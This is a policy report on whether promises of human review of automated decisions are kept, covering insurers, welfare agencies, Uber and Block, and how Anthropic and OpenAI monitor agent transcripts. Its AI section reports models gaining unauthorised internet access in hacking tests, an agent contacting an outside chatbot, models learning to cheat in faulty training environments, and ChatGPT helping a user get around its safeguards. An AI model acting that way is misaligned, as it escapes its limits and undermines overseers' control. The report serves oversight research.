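UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over a similar promise. The company says in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older people. Patients and their families sued in 2023, alleging that software called nH Predict made those decisions instead. The software belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after a hospital stay.

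UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which describes nH Predict as a planning tool that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility and what help she will need afterwards. According to the company, care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, may approve coverage but may not deny it. If they have doubts, they refer the case to a medical director, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides without relying on the software. The company also says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for requests to enter a facility in May 2023.

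The company had about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors at naviHealth. If each director reviewed cases for five hours a day and spent 20 minutes on each, they could handle about 1,830 cases a day when all of them were working. That may be enough, but UnitedHealth's filing doesn't include the number of cases that coordinators refer, so an outsider can't tell whether the directors are short of time. Nothing comparable to Cigna's scorecards has become public.

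The plaintiffs have a better argument if they focus on how the software influences decisions. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to stay. The software can therefore affect when someone first considers ending coverage, even if a doctor always makes the decision. Whether it also affects the decision depends on how the company trains, pays and assesses its staff.

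In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on these points (*Order*, 2026). They include records of the performance evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors back to November 2017. The company must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgement and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It does not have to produce the source code or underlying data. That division is sensible for judging a promise of human review, because while the source code would show how the software makes predictions, personnel records could show what happened to employees who disagreed with them.

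UnitedHealth Group still denied the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and noted that the court had not approved a class action. The plaintiffs had until 14 October to name their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

### When appeals reverse almost every denial

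Evidence from 2026 raises doubts about insurers' first reviews, whichever software they use. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, 19 insurers denied 12 percent of these requests in June 2024. Patients or their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials.

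Out of every 1,000 requests, insurers therefore denied 120, received about 22 appeals and reversed about 21 of those denials. At least one denial in six was reversed on appeal. The other 98 or so denials were not appealed, and some of them were probably wrong too, though patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of the appealed denials, according to a July 2026 letter from two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Such a high rate is hard to reconcile with careful first reviews by fully informed doctors. One innocent explanation is that the appeals supplied documents missing from the original requests. In that case, the insurer could have asked for those documents before refusing.

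These figures are poor evidence against nH Predict. They date from June 2024, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators had stopped using the tool for admissions more than a year earlier. naviHealth denied 14 percent of requests, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests themselves, according to the hospital association AHA. That difference could reflect the company's policies or patients as easily as its software.

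The large insurers have told the Senate subcommittee that AI does not make their final decisions. Blumenthal (2025), one of the two senators, complained that the public must rely on "little more than insurers' promises". An earlier investigation by the subcommittee had found signs that employees may have been pressured to follow machine-generated recommendations. The July letter asks UnitedHealth how many employees, contractors and doctors evaluate requests each year, and how many requests, denials and appeals there are. With those figures, anyone could calculate the average number of requests per reviewer, but the company would still have to disclose how long its doctors spend on a case.

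### Benefits agencies that removed the check

Under the Robodebt scheme, Australia responded to a shortage of reviewers by removing human review. The welfare department had long compared the income that benefit recipients reported with their tax records. When the two differed, an officer investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. Staff completed about 20,000 investigations a year. From 2016 an automated system sent out as many as 20,000 letters a week, roughly fifty times the old rate, and recipients had to explain the difference themselves.

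If they couldn't, the system often spread their yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest of the year. The calculation would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, so she would appear to owe money. An officer with her payslips would have seen the mistake quickly.

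The government conceded in court in 2019 that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its *Report*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

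Michigan's unemployment agency used software to issue fraud findings. Its MiDAS system, introduced in October 2013, sent claimants questionnaires about discrepancies in their records and could treat a missing reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. When the agency later re-examined its findings up to August 2015, 85 percent of the 40,195 made by software alone turned out to be wrong.

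Employees played some part in another 22,589 findings of fraud. Even with their involvement, 44 percent of those findings, almost 10,000, were wrong. Human involvement may well have helped, but the comparison is rough because staff may have received different kinds of cases. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by claimants.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to an employee for review. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, found that the employee was not told the reasons for the score. The model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, so the employee could not tell whether an application had scored high because of its contents or because the applicant was not Dutch.

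A reviewer in this position can check the whole file for errors, but she can't judge whether it should have been selected. Even with more time, she could not find out which factors counted against the applicant. She may also show automation bias by assuming that a high score means there is something to find.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that officials, lawmakers and courts had all applied harsh rules under which a family could lose its entire benefit over a small mistake. Even a well-informed reviewer would have had to apply those rules. The government resigned in January 2021, and the Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

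### What Uber could not prove

Uber's software flagged several drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber deactivated their accounts. The drivers argued that these were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that people had made the decisions and that members of a specialist risk team had examined the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but an appeal court was not convinced.

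The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or level of knowledge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court ordered Uber to explain to the drivers how it had reached its decisions. In October 2023 another Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully.

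The ruling doesn't establish whether Uber's employees read the files carefully. Only Uber could have documented their work, and the court held the lack of evidence against the company. A company that wants to rely on human review in a similar dispute should therefore be able to show who reviewed the case and what that person knew and considered.

The court's ruling against Ola on the same day was mainly about the company's use of software to manage drivers who were still working. Ola gave drivers a fraud score and an earnings profile, which could influence the work they received. The court ordered the company to explain how it used the score and the profile. A firm can have people review its dismissals and still make many smaller decisions that no person sees.

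### Block's unread alerts

Banks and payment companies use software to flag transactions that may involve money laundering, and their staff must investigate the alerts and report suspicious activity to the authorities. A company that leaves alerts unopened can therefore break the law, even if it has made no public promise of human review.

The New York State Department of Financial Services fined Block, the owner of the payment service Cash App, $40 million in April 2025. Its consent order found that Block's compliance programme had not kept up with the company's growth. The backlog of alerts had risen from about 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 in 2020. The regulator treated the backlog itself as evidence that Block had too few resources for the work, and did not need to show that any particular alert concerned a crime. It also required Block to hire an independent monitor.

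The shortage of reviewers may have been small. If the backlog grew by 151,000 alerts over two years, Block fell behind by about 200 a day. At 15 minutes per alert, ten more reviewers on shift could have kept up. Some alerts lead to investigations that last for hours, so Block probably needed more than ten, but even several times that many would have been a modest expense for a company of its size.

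Block's backlog at least left a record. Rushed or automatic closures would have hidden the problem from anyone who looked only at the queue.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend whom immigration officers should pursue and what action to take. The department describes it as a rules-based workflow tool and says an official reviews every recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests and published its findings in 2024. In August 2025 it complained to the UK's data protection regulator.

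According to the documents, officials have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The Home Office may have a good reason for this, since written explanations help it find faults in the tool. But the rule makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it, and the records contain reasons only for rejections, which already show that the official exercised judgement.

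None of this proves that officials approve recommendations without thinking. To find out, the regulator would need to know how often officials reject recommendations and how long they spend on each. The Home Office could remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason whether officials accept or reject a recommendation, or by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

### How the cases compare

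| Case | Promise or duty of human review | Main problem | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | A medical director decides medical necessity | Too little time per case, and reportedly no patient file | Unproven; trial date in November 2027 |
| UnitedHealth | Clinical staff and physicians decide | Disputed; no public figures on time per case | Unproven; evidence-gathering continued in September 2026 |
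| Robodebt | No promise to review each debt | Checks removed as volume rose | Further A$475 million settlement in 2025 |
| MiDAS | No promise to review each fraud finding | Software decided alone in most cases | $20 million settlement in 2022 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | An employee examined high-risk applications | No information about why the model had selected them | Fine for discriminatory data use in 2021 |
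| Uber | Uber said that its risk team reviewed deactivations | No proof of meaningful involvement | Uber lost on appeal; penalty in 2023 |
| Block | Legal duty to investigate alerts | Too few staff | $40 million fine in 2025 |
| Home Office | An official reviews every recommendation | Rejecting takes more work than accepting | Complaint to the regulator in 2025 |

More staff would have helped most at Block, where the company only needed more people to read the alerts already waiting. Robodebt also began with a shortage of staff, but hiring alone could not have solved it, because fifty times as many investigations would have required about fifty times as many officers. The department could have kept its reviewers by pursuing fewer cases, starting with the largest discrepancies.

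Cigna's doctors were short of time because of how the company chose to use them. It could have hired 30 more, but then many of the small denials would no longer have been worth making. A promise of review is especially likely to be broken when keeping it would cost the organisation more than the decisions it covers are worth. The Dutch reviewers needed an explanation of the score more than extra time.

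Robodebt and MiDAS did some of the worst documented damage, but neither involved a broken promise of human review, because the agencies using them had not told people that an employee would check each case. Anyone who looks only for broken promises would miss both systems. They were unlawful or unfair for other reasons, though a human reviewer might have caught the errors.

A written promise can still help the people affected. Federal Medicare law blocked most of the claims against UnitedHealth, but the judge let the patients sue over the company's statement that clinical staff and physicians would decide. As a result, the company now has to hand over its records on how it trained, paid and disciplined its reviewers.

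## The record in AI companies' review of agents and user conversations

Most of the evidence about review at AI companies comes from the companies themselves, whereas leaks and court orders have revealed how some insurers' reviewers work. Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, complain that AI companies disclose this evidence voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own measures. As far as GovAI is aware, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about how they check their internal agents' transcripts after the fact. This makes them easier to criticise than competitors that have published nothing.

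### How a transcript reaches a person

These companies use agents to write code, run experiments and test new models. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Nobody could read everything they produce. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need at least 3,500 years to read the text those agents generated in 88 hours.

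AI monitors therefore read the transcripts first. At Anthropic, monitors flag transcripts that look harmful, automated filters discard likely false alarms, and AI systems summarise what remains. People then review about 50 transcripts a week.

OpenAI's monitor reviews each coding session within about 30 minutes of it ending and grades any problem by severity. Members of OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams receive the moderate-severity alerts, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site. OpenAI reserves the highest grade for rarer and more serious cases, such as an agent that consistently schemes against the company. No real session received that grade in the system's first five months.

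Most flags at Anthropic lead only to more automated sorting, whereas an alert of moderate severity at OpenAI is supposed to reach a person. The word "flag" can therefore mislead anyone who compares the two companies.

### The share of activity that people review

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts its agents produce, so Pistillo and colleagues infer it. If 100,000 flags a week are 0.1% to 0.2% of transcripts, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. OpenAI has said only that it monitored "tens of millions" of sessions, so the high end of the estimate for OpenAI is ten times the low end.

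| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One week | Five months |
| Sessions monitored | 50 to 100 million (inferred) | Tens of millions |
| Flags or alerts | About 100,000 | About 1,000 of moderate severity |
| Sent to people | About 50 | About 1,000 |
| Share of all sessions | 0.00005 to 0.0001 percent | 0.001 to 0.01 percent |

People at Anthropic review at most one transcript in a million, and one flagged transcript in 2,000. This estimate assumes that the flag rate in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and the number of human reviews in the company's August 2026 risk report describe the same system at about the same time. Both figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and each transcript counts once whether the agent worked for a minute or a day.

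The percentages leave out people who watch their own agents work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage" among the company's safeguards. An engineer who notices that her agent has deleted the wrong files has reviewed its work, even if no safety team has opened the transcript. The 0.0001 percent figure covers only dedicated safety review, so the share of agent activity that somebody sees must be higher.

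OpenAI's 1,000 alerts over five months come to about 46 a week, almost the same as Anthropic's 50. OpenAI appears to review a share of its sessions at least ten times as large as Anthropic's because its session total is much smaller, and the two companies may count sessions differently. Many of OpenAI's alerts also came from its own staff, who had provoked the agents to test the monitor.

### What the companies had promised

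Neither percentage shows a broken promise. Anthropic's February report names "internal monitoring and security controls" as its safeguards against sabotage by its models. That commits the company to monitoring, but not to having a person read every flag. In August it disclosed that people see only what remains after filtering. OpenAI said it passes moderate alerts to two teams, and the published numbers are consistent with that. It would have fallen short if the teams had left some of those alerts unopened, but the count of escalated alerts doesn't show whether they did.

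To keep a promise to review every flag, Anthropic would have needed 800 reviewers, if each spent 25 hours a week on transcripts. At 12 minutes per flag, 100,000 flags a week take 20,000 hours to review. For comparison, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026.

The 50 weekly reviews themselves need very little staff time. At 12 minutes each they take ten hours in total, and a team of four would have time to spend two hours on each. Anthropic could probably review several times as many, though whether it should depends on what the filters discard.

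Suppose 20 of the week's 100,000 flagged transcripts show serious misbehaviour. If the filters rank transcripts well, all 20 could be among the 50 that people see. If the filters do no better than chance, people would see one of the 20 about once every two years. People see the same number of transcripts in both cases, so the important question is how well the filters choose them.

Anthropic has published little evidence of how well its human review works. In its August report, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, the company concedes that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". It does report how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but GovAI points out that a later filter can discard a flagged transcript, and that Anthropic doesn't report how many reach a person. Even if the monitor, the filters and the reviewers each catch 90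 percent of the problems that reach them, the whole process catches only about 73 percent.

OpenAI's monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and others they had not. This is encouraging, but GovAI objects that matching employees' reports proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

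### How long review takes

OpenAI has published an unusually exact timeline of one incident, in which an agent used the internet's address system to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

Only about a tenth of the delay therefore came before a reviewer opened the case, so a larger team watching the queue would have saved three minutes at most. The timeline doesn't make clear whether the reviewer needed the rest of the time to understand what the agent was doing, lacked the authority to stop it, or had to find someone who could. Pistillo and colleagues infer from another OpenAI document that OpenAI expects reviewers to dismiss a false alarm quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. If that standard already applied, OpenAI missed it by two hours.

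Anthropic says that its reviews "almost always happen within a week" of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. A week is reasonable for finding out whether a model tends to misbehave, but far too long for stopping an agent that is already doing damage, so Anthropic has to rely on automated blocks for that.

A sudden rise in flags could lengthen these delays. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 reviews a week, people would need 100 weeks to read them all, while the agents kept working and set off more flags.

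The example is a useful warning, but it rests on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that all 5,000 transcripts would get through the filters to human reviewers, creating a backlog of 100 weeks. Anthropic's monitors already flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, so another 5,000 would raise the total by 5 percent, and at the usual rate the filters would pass two or three of them to people. The second is that people can review at most 50 transcripts a week, when 50 may be the number that the filters leave. Reviewing 5,000 transcripts at 12 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, which 40 people could do in a week. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency but doubt that this would be enough. Reviewers might also need to read only the first few transcripts before stopping the agents, since flags from one incident are likely to have one cause.

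### Problems that never reached a reviewer

The most serious failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened before any reviewer could have been slow or careless.

In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. An outside partner had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration left it connected to the internet although the models had been told that it was not. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access, none of which the company noticed at the time.

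Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had monitored its coding agents but largely overlooked tests. It watched some high-risk tests in real time and otherwise ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It didn't disclose the sample's size. A random sample of 10 percent, for example, would have a 10 percent chance of including an incident that appears in a single transcript.

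Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. The earliest incident known at that point dated from April. The search eventually covered about 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company found a fourth incident, from January, only in August. Automated scans selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Reading those at 12 minutes each would take more than 1,700 person-years, so Anthropic used AI models for most of that review too.

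Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents. It has also added software that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

The second failure is harder to excuse because the monitoring software existed and somebody had switched it off. Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on these conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this affected about 133 million exchanges with roughly 50,000 contractors.

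A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Nothing that would have raised a flag was recorded or sent for review, so the review queue would have looked normal throughout.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, scan everything the contractors had written. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmful or legitimate purposes. This is fairly reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but less so about the rest, which nobody is reported to have sampled.

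The gap also made a statement in Anthropic's February report inaccurate. The report listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the company's protections, meaning that Anthropic checks people allowed to use its models without the filters. The contractors were in effect such users, but outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could have stopped even a modestly capable attacker. Anthropic now says that it did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in that report, and has raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. This looks like an oversight rather than a deception, but readers of the February report would have believed that a check was in place when it was not.

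### When flags outpaced the reviewers

Anthropic has also described a case in which its reviewers could not keep up. Its models learn partly by attempting many practice tasks, called training environments, and receiving a score. Some of these tasks are faulty. For instance, a task may let a model score well by cheating, and the model may then learn to cheat elsewhere. Automated checks flag suspect environments, and a person has to decide what to do about each one.

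By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and problems were accumulating faster than people could fix or remove them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments used for its production models for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the pause it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. In effect, the company cut the number of new items to match its review capacity, which few of the organisations in the earlier cases did.

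Even after the process was rebuilt, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic didn't say how often this happened or how long reviewers spent on each flag. They may have been rushed or had alert fatigue. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more accurate, which would help with both.

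Anthropic suspects that its remaining faults in this area contributed to the incidents in its hacking tests. If so, some human decisions to dismiss a flag had consequences outside the company, but Anthropic has not traced any incident to a particular decision.

### Conversations with the public

AI companies also monitor what customers ask their chatbots to do, and here too software selects what human reviewers see. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding and gives it a priority score for human review. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94 percent of those the classifier rated high priority. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations.

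At that rate, a service with ten million harmless conversations a day would get 100,000 false flags, and spending two minutes on each would take more than 650 reviewers. In practice, the priority score therefore determines whether a person reads a flagged conversation. Zhang and colleagues compared the method with another AI system, so their results don't show how many harmful conversations a careful person would have found.

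Threats of violence are the best-known reason for human review of user conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI said that a small team of trained reviewers examines conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others. The team can ban accounts, and the company may tell the police about imminent threats of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not promise to review every such conversation or report every threat.

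Two months earlier, OpenAI had flagged a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence. It did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, according to police, the 18-year-old killed two members of her family at home and six people at her former school, five of them children.

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, says the central allegation is that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police, and Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Other lawsuits blame the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, for blocking the recommendation. *New lawsuits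 claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies those claims.

No court has decided which account is right. If the allegations are true, the review worked, in that the software flagged the conversations and people read them and reached a judgement that many would now share. But the reviewers lacked the authority to act on that judgement, and hiring more of them would not have changed that. If OpenAI's denial is right, the main questions are where the company set its threshold for calling the police and whether the reviewers applied it sensibly. A low threshold can also do harm, since many people write about violence without intending any, and a visit from armed police can be dangerous.

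*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that a journalist who obtained some of the conversations found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised after the shooting, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The court can test this allegation by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it has since changed.

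Anthropic has reported at least two users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a man who told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and that Anthropic's chief executive was his target. The company notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. A spokesperson said the process had worked as intended. The man said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September.

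Almost four days is a long time if a threat is real. The delay included a weekend, which suggests that outsiders should ask whether any such team has someone on duty on Saturdays and Sundays. The second referral, six weeks later, concerned threats against a sheriff's office in Florida. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell whether it applied its rules consistently.

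Bans also create work for reviewers. Anthropic reports that it received 398,000 appeals against account bans in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 of those bans, or about 11 percent. Spending ten minutes on each appeal would occupy about 126 people full-time. The company says banned users may "request a review" of its decision. Like Meta's similar wording, this doesn't commit it to using a human reviewer.

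Some business customers will now have to supply the reviewers themselves. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic's software flags possible misuse, while the customer keeps the conversations in its own storage and investigates the alerts. This protects confidential data, but who reviews the flags will differ from one customer to the next, and a customer with nobody available may leave them unread.

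### Approving actions and code

The reviews described so far take place after an agent has acted. Approval beforehand is a stronger safeguard in principle, but users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and most testers let a dangerous command through. Approval is also harder late in a long session, because the person has more to read before she can tell whether an action makes sense. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that the longest 0.1 percent of Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months.

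Approval also slows the work down. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions inside the company spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Removing the person could in theory make a session up to five times as fast, so there is a strong incentive to approve quickly or to let software approve instead. OpenAI has also developed an automated reviewer for its coding agent. Apollo Research has tested both companies' automated reviewers by inserting failures into real transcripts, but neither company has published a comparable test of the people who review flags.

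AI output has grown most visibly in code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. By November 2026, Claude had written more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. That figure doesn't show how much of the code a person read before it was merged, or how often reviewers rejected a change, so it can't be compared with the 97 percent for permission prompts. Anthropic warned in February that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It runs an automated review of changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. This may catch faults that a tired engineer would miss, but it is not human review.

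In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If, for illustration, checking a piece of work took a tenth of the time the agent spent on it, staff would need 57 percent of their day to check everything. They would probably check less, or check faster. Automated tests can do part of the checking.

People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. Anthropic said in a November 2026 filing to investors that it was considering a requirement that people review and approve certain decisions as agents take over more of its research. It has not said which decisions, so it has not yet made a commitment that anyone could check.

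## How common unkept promises are

Nobody appears to have counted how often organisations break promises of human review. Cases such as Cigna's denials and Block's backlog show how review can fail, but they became public through leaks and investigations, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

### What a rate would measure

The rate of unkept promises is the share of promises of a given kind that organisations fail to keep. For example, among companies that promise a human decision on every appeal, it is the share that break that promise.

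How common unkept promises are depends on how many misses count as a failure. Suppose ten companies promise to review every flag, and each receives 10,000 flags a month. Nine miss one flag each, and the tenth misses 5,000. All ten have broken their promise, but together they have left only about 5 percent of the flags unread. A useful study would report both the share of companies that broke their promise and the share of flags left unread.

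In the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act, the failure rate depends heavily on whether one counts whole services or individual obligations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 large platforms and search engines. Auditors gave 19 of them (83 percent) a negative overall opinion, but only 6 percent of their opinions on individual obligations were negative. Neither figure measures human review, but the rate of unkept review promises would also depend on what was counted.

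### Incomplete lists

No authority keeps a list of promises of human review, which companies scatter across terms of service, help pages and contracts. For public bodies, lists of the AI systems they use could be a starting point for finding these promises, but the lists have large gaps. In 2024, 70 government organisations told the Netherlands Court of Audit about 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that only 5 percent of these were in the official register of algorithms.

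New York has similar gaps. An audit of four state agencies found that the state had no inventory of its AI, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). New York City publishes a yearly list of its AI tools but relies on agencies to report their own, and the list is still incomplete, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

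Canada's federal AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems from 42 of the government's more than 200 institutions. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) could not find an entry for Chinook, a tool immigration officials use to process visa applications, though it may be listed under another name.

The number of reported AI uses can also change while actual use stays the same. US federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70 percent more than a year earlier. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency began to include research projects.

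An agency can exempt an AI system from the closest scrutiny by saying that people make the decisions. US agencies must apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, but only if its output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. For 2025, they listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out, often because they said the AI's output wasn't the principal basis. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis.

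New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, creates a similar difficulty. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer may therefore fall outside the law if its recruiters make their own decisions. An employer whose recruiters simply follow the score is covered but can claim that they decide for themselves, and an inspector would have to watch them at work to check.

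### What auditors have checked

Government auditors often have the power to inspect an organisation's records, but their reviews of AI have mostly tested things other than human review. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) compared nine algorithms with a set of basic requirements. Three met all of them, and the problems with the other six included unchecked bias and poor control over who could access the systems. One of the nine approves straightforward applications for housing benefit and sends the rest to an official. The court's summary doesn't describe any test of how well officials review those applications.

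The court chose the nine algorithms partly because they carried high risks or affected many people, so its result doesn't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms fall short. Even a random sample of nine with the same result would be compatible with a true share between about 30 and 93 percent.

A measured failure rate also depends on how closely the inspector looks. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection examined the bias audits that 32 companies had published under Local Law 144 and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The sample therefore excluded employers that had published nothing.

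The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and 75 percent of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, so the small number of complaints it received is weak evidence of compliance. Local Law 144 requires bias audits and notices to candidates but doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so these findings don't measure human review.

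For appeals, the audits under the Digital Services Act come closest to full coverage, with 23 of the 25 services that had to be audited. In the 2024/2025 round, auditors gave more negative opinions on the content moderation rules than on any others, and the article on users' complaints had some of the worst results. KPMG attributes the negative opinions on users' means of redress to delays and weak handling of disputes. A platform can be slow or careless with complaints even if a person decides every one, so these opinions don't show how often software decides alone.

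The audits also have weaknesses. Platforms hire their own auditors, and the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises first-round auditors for their apparent reluctance to interpret the law and notes that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks for compliance. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round but the highest share of any service in the second. Because methods varied between reports, that could reflect a change at Wikipedia or in how its auditor tested it.

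### What registers leave out

Registers often mention human oversight without recording whether it takes place. Canada's border agency uses a tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, drawing on 28 banks of personal data. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the tool's register entry about how officers review the flags, so a reader can't tell whether a flag is advice or automatically triggers a check. They cite a finding that only 4 percent of 303 automated tools in Canada had a publicly available government assessment. Their study covers only the register's contents, so it doesn't show how officers handle the flags.

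*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a register entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide on benefits. According to the entry, the caseworker has the final say. A study participant pointed out that the entry couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, for example, or have to justify each disagreement with Avola to quality assurance staff.

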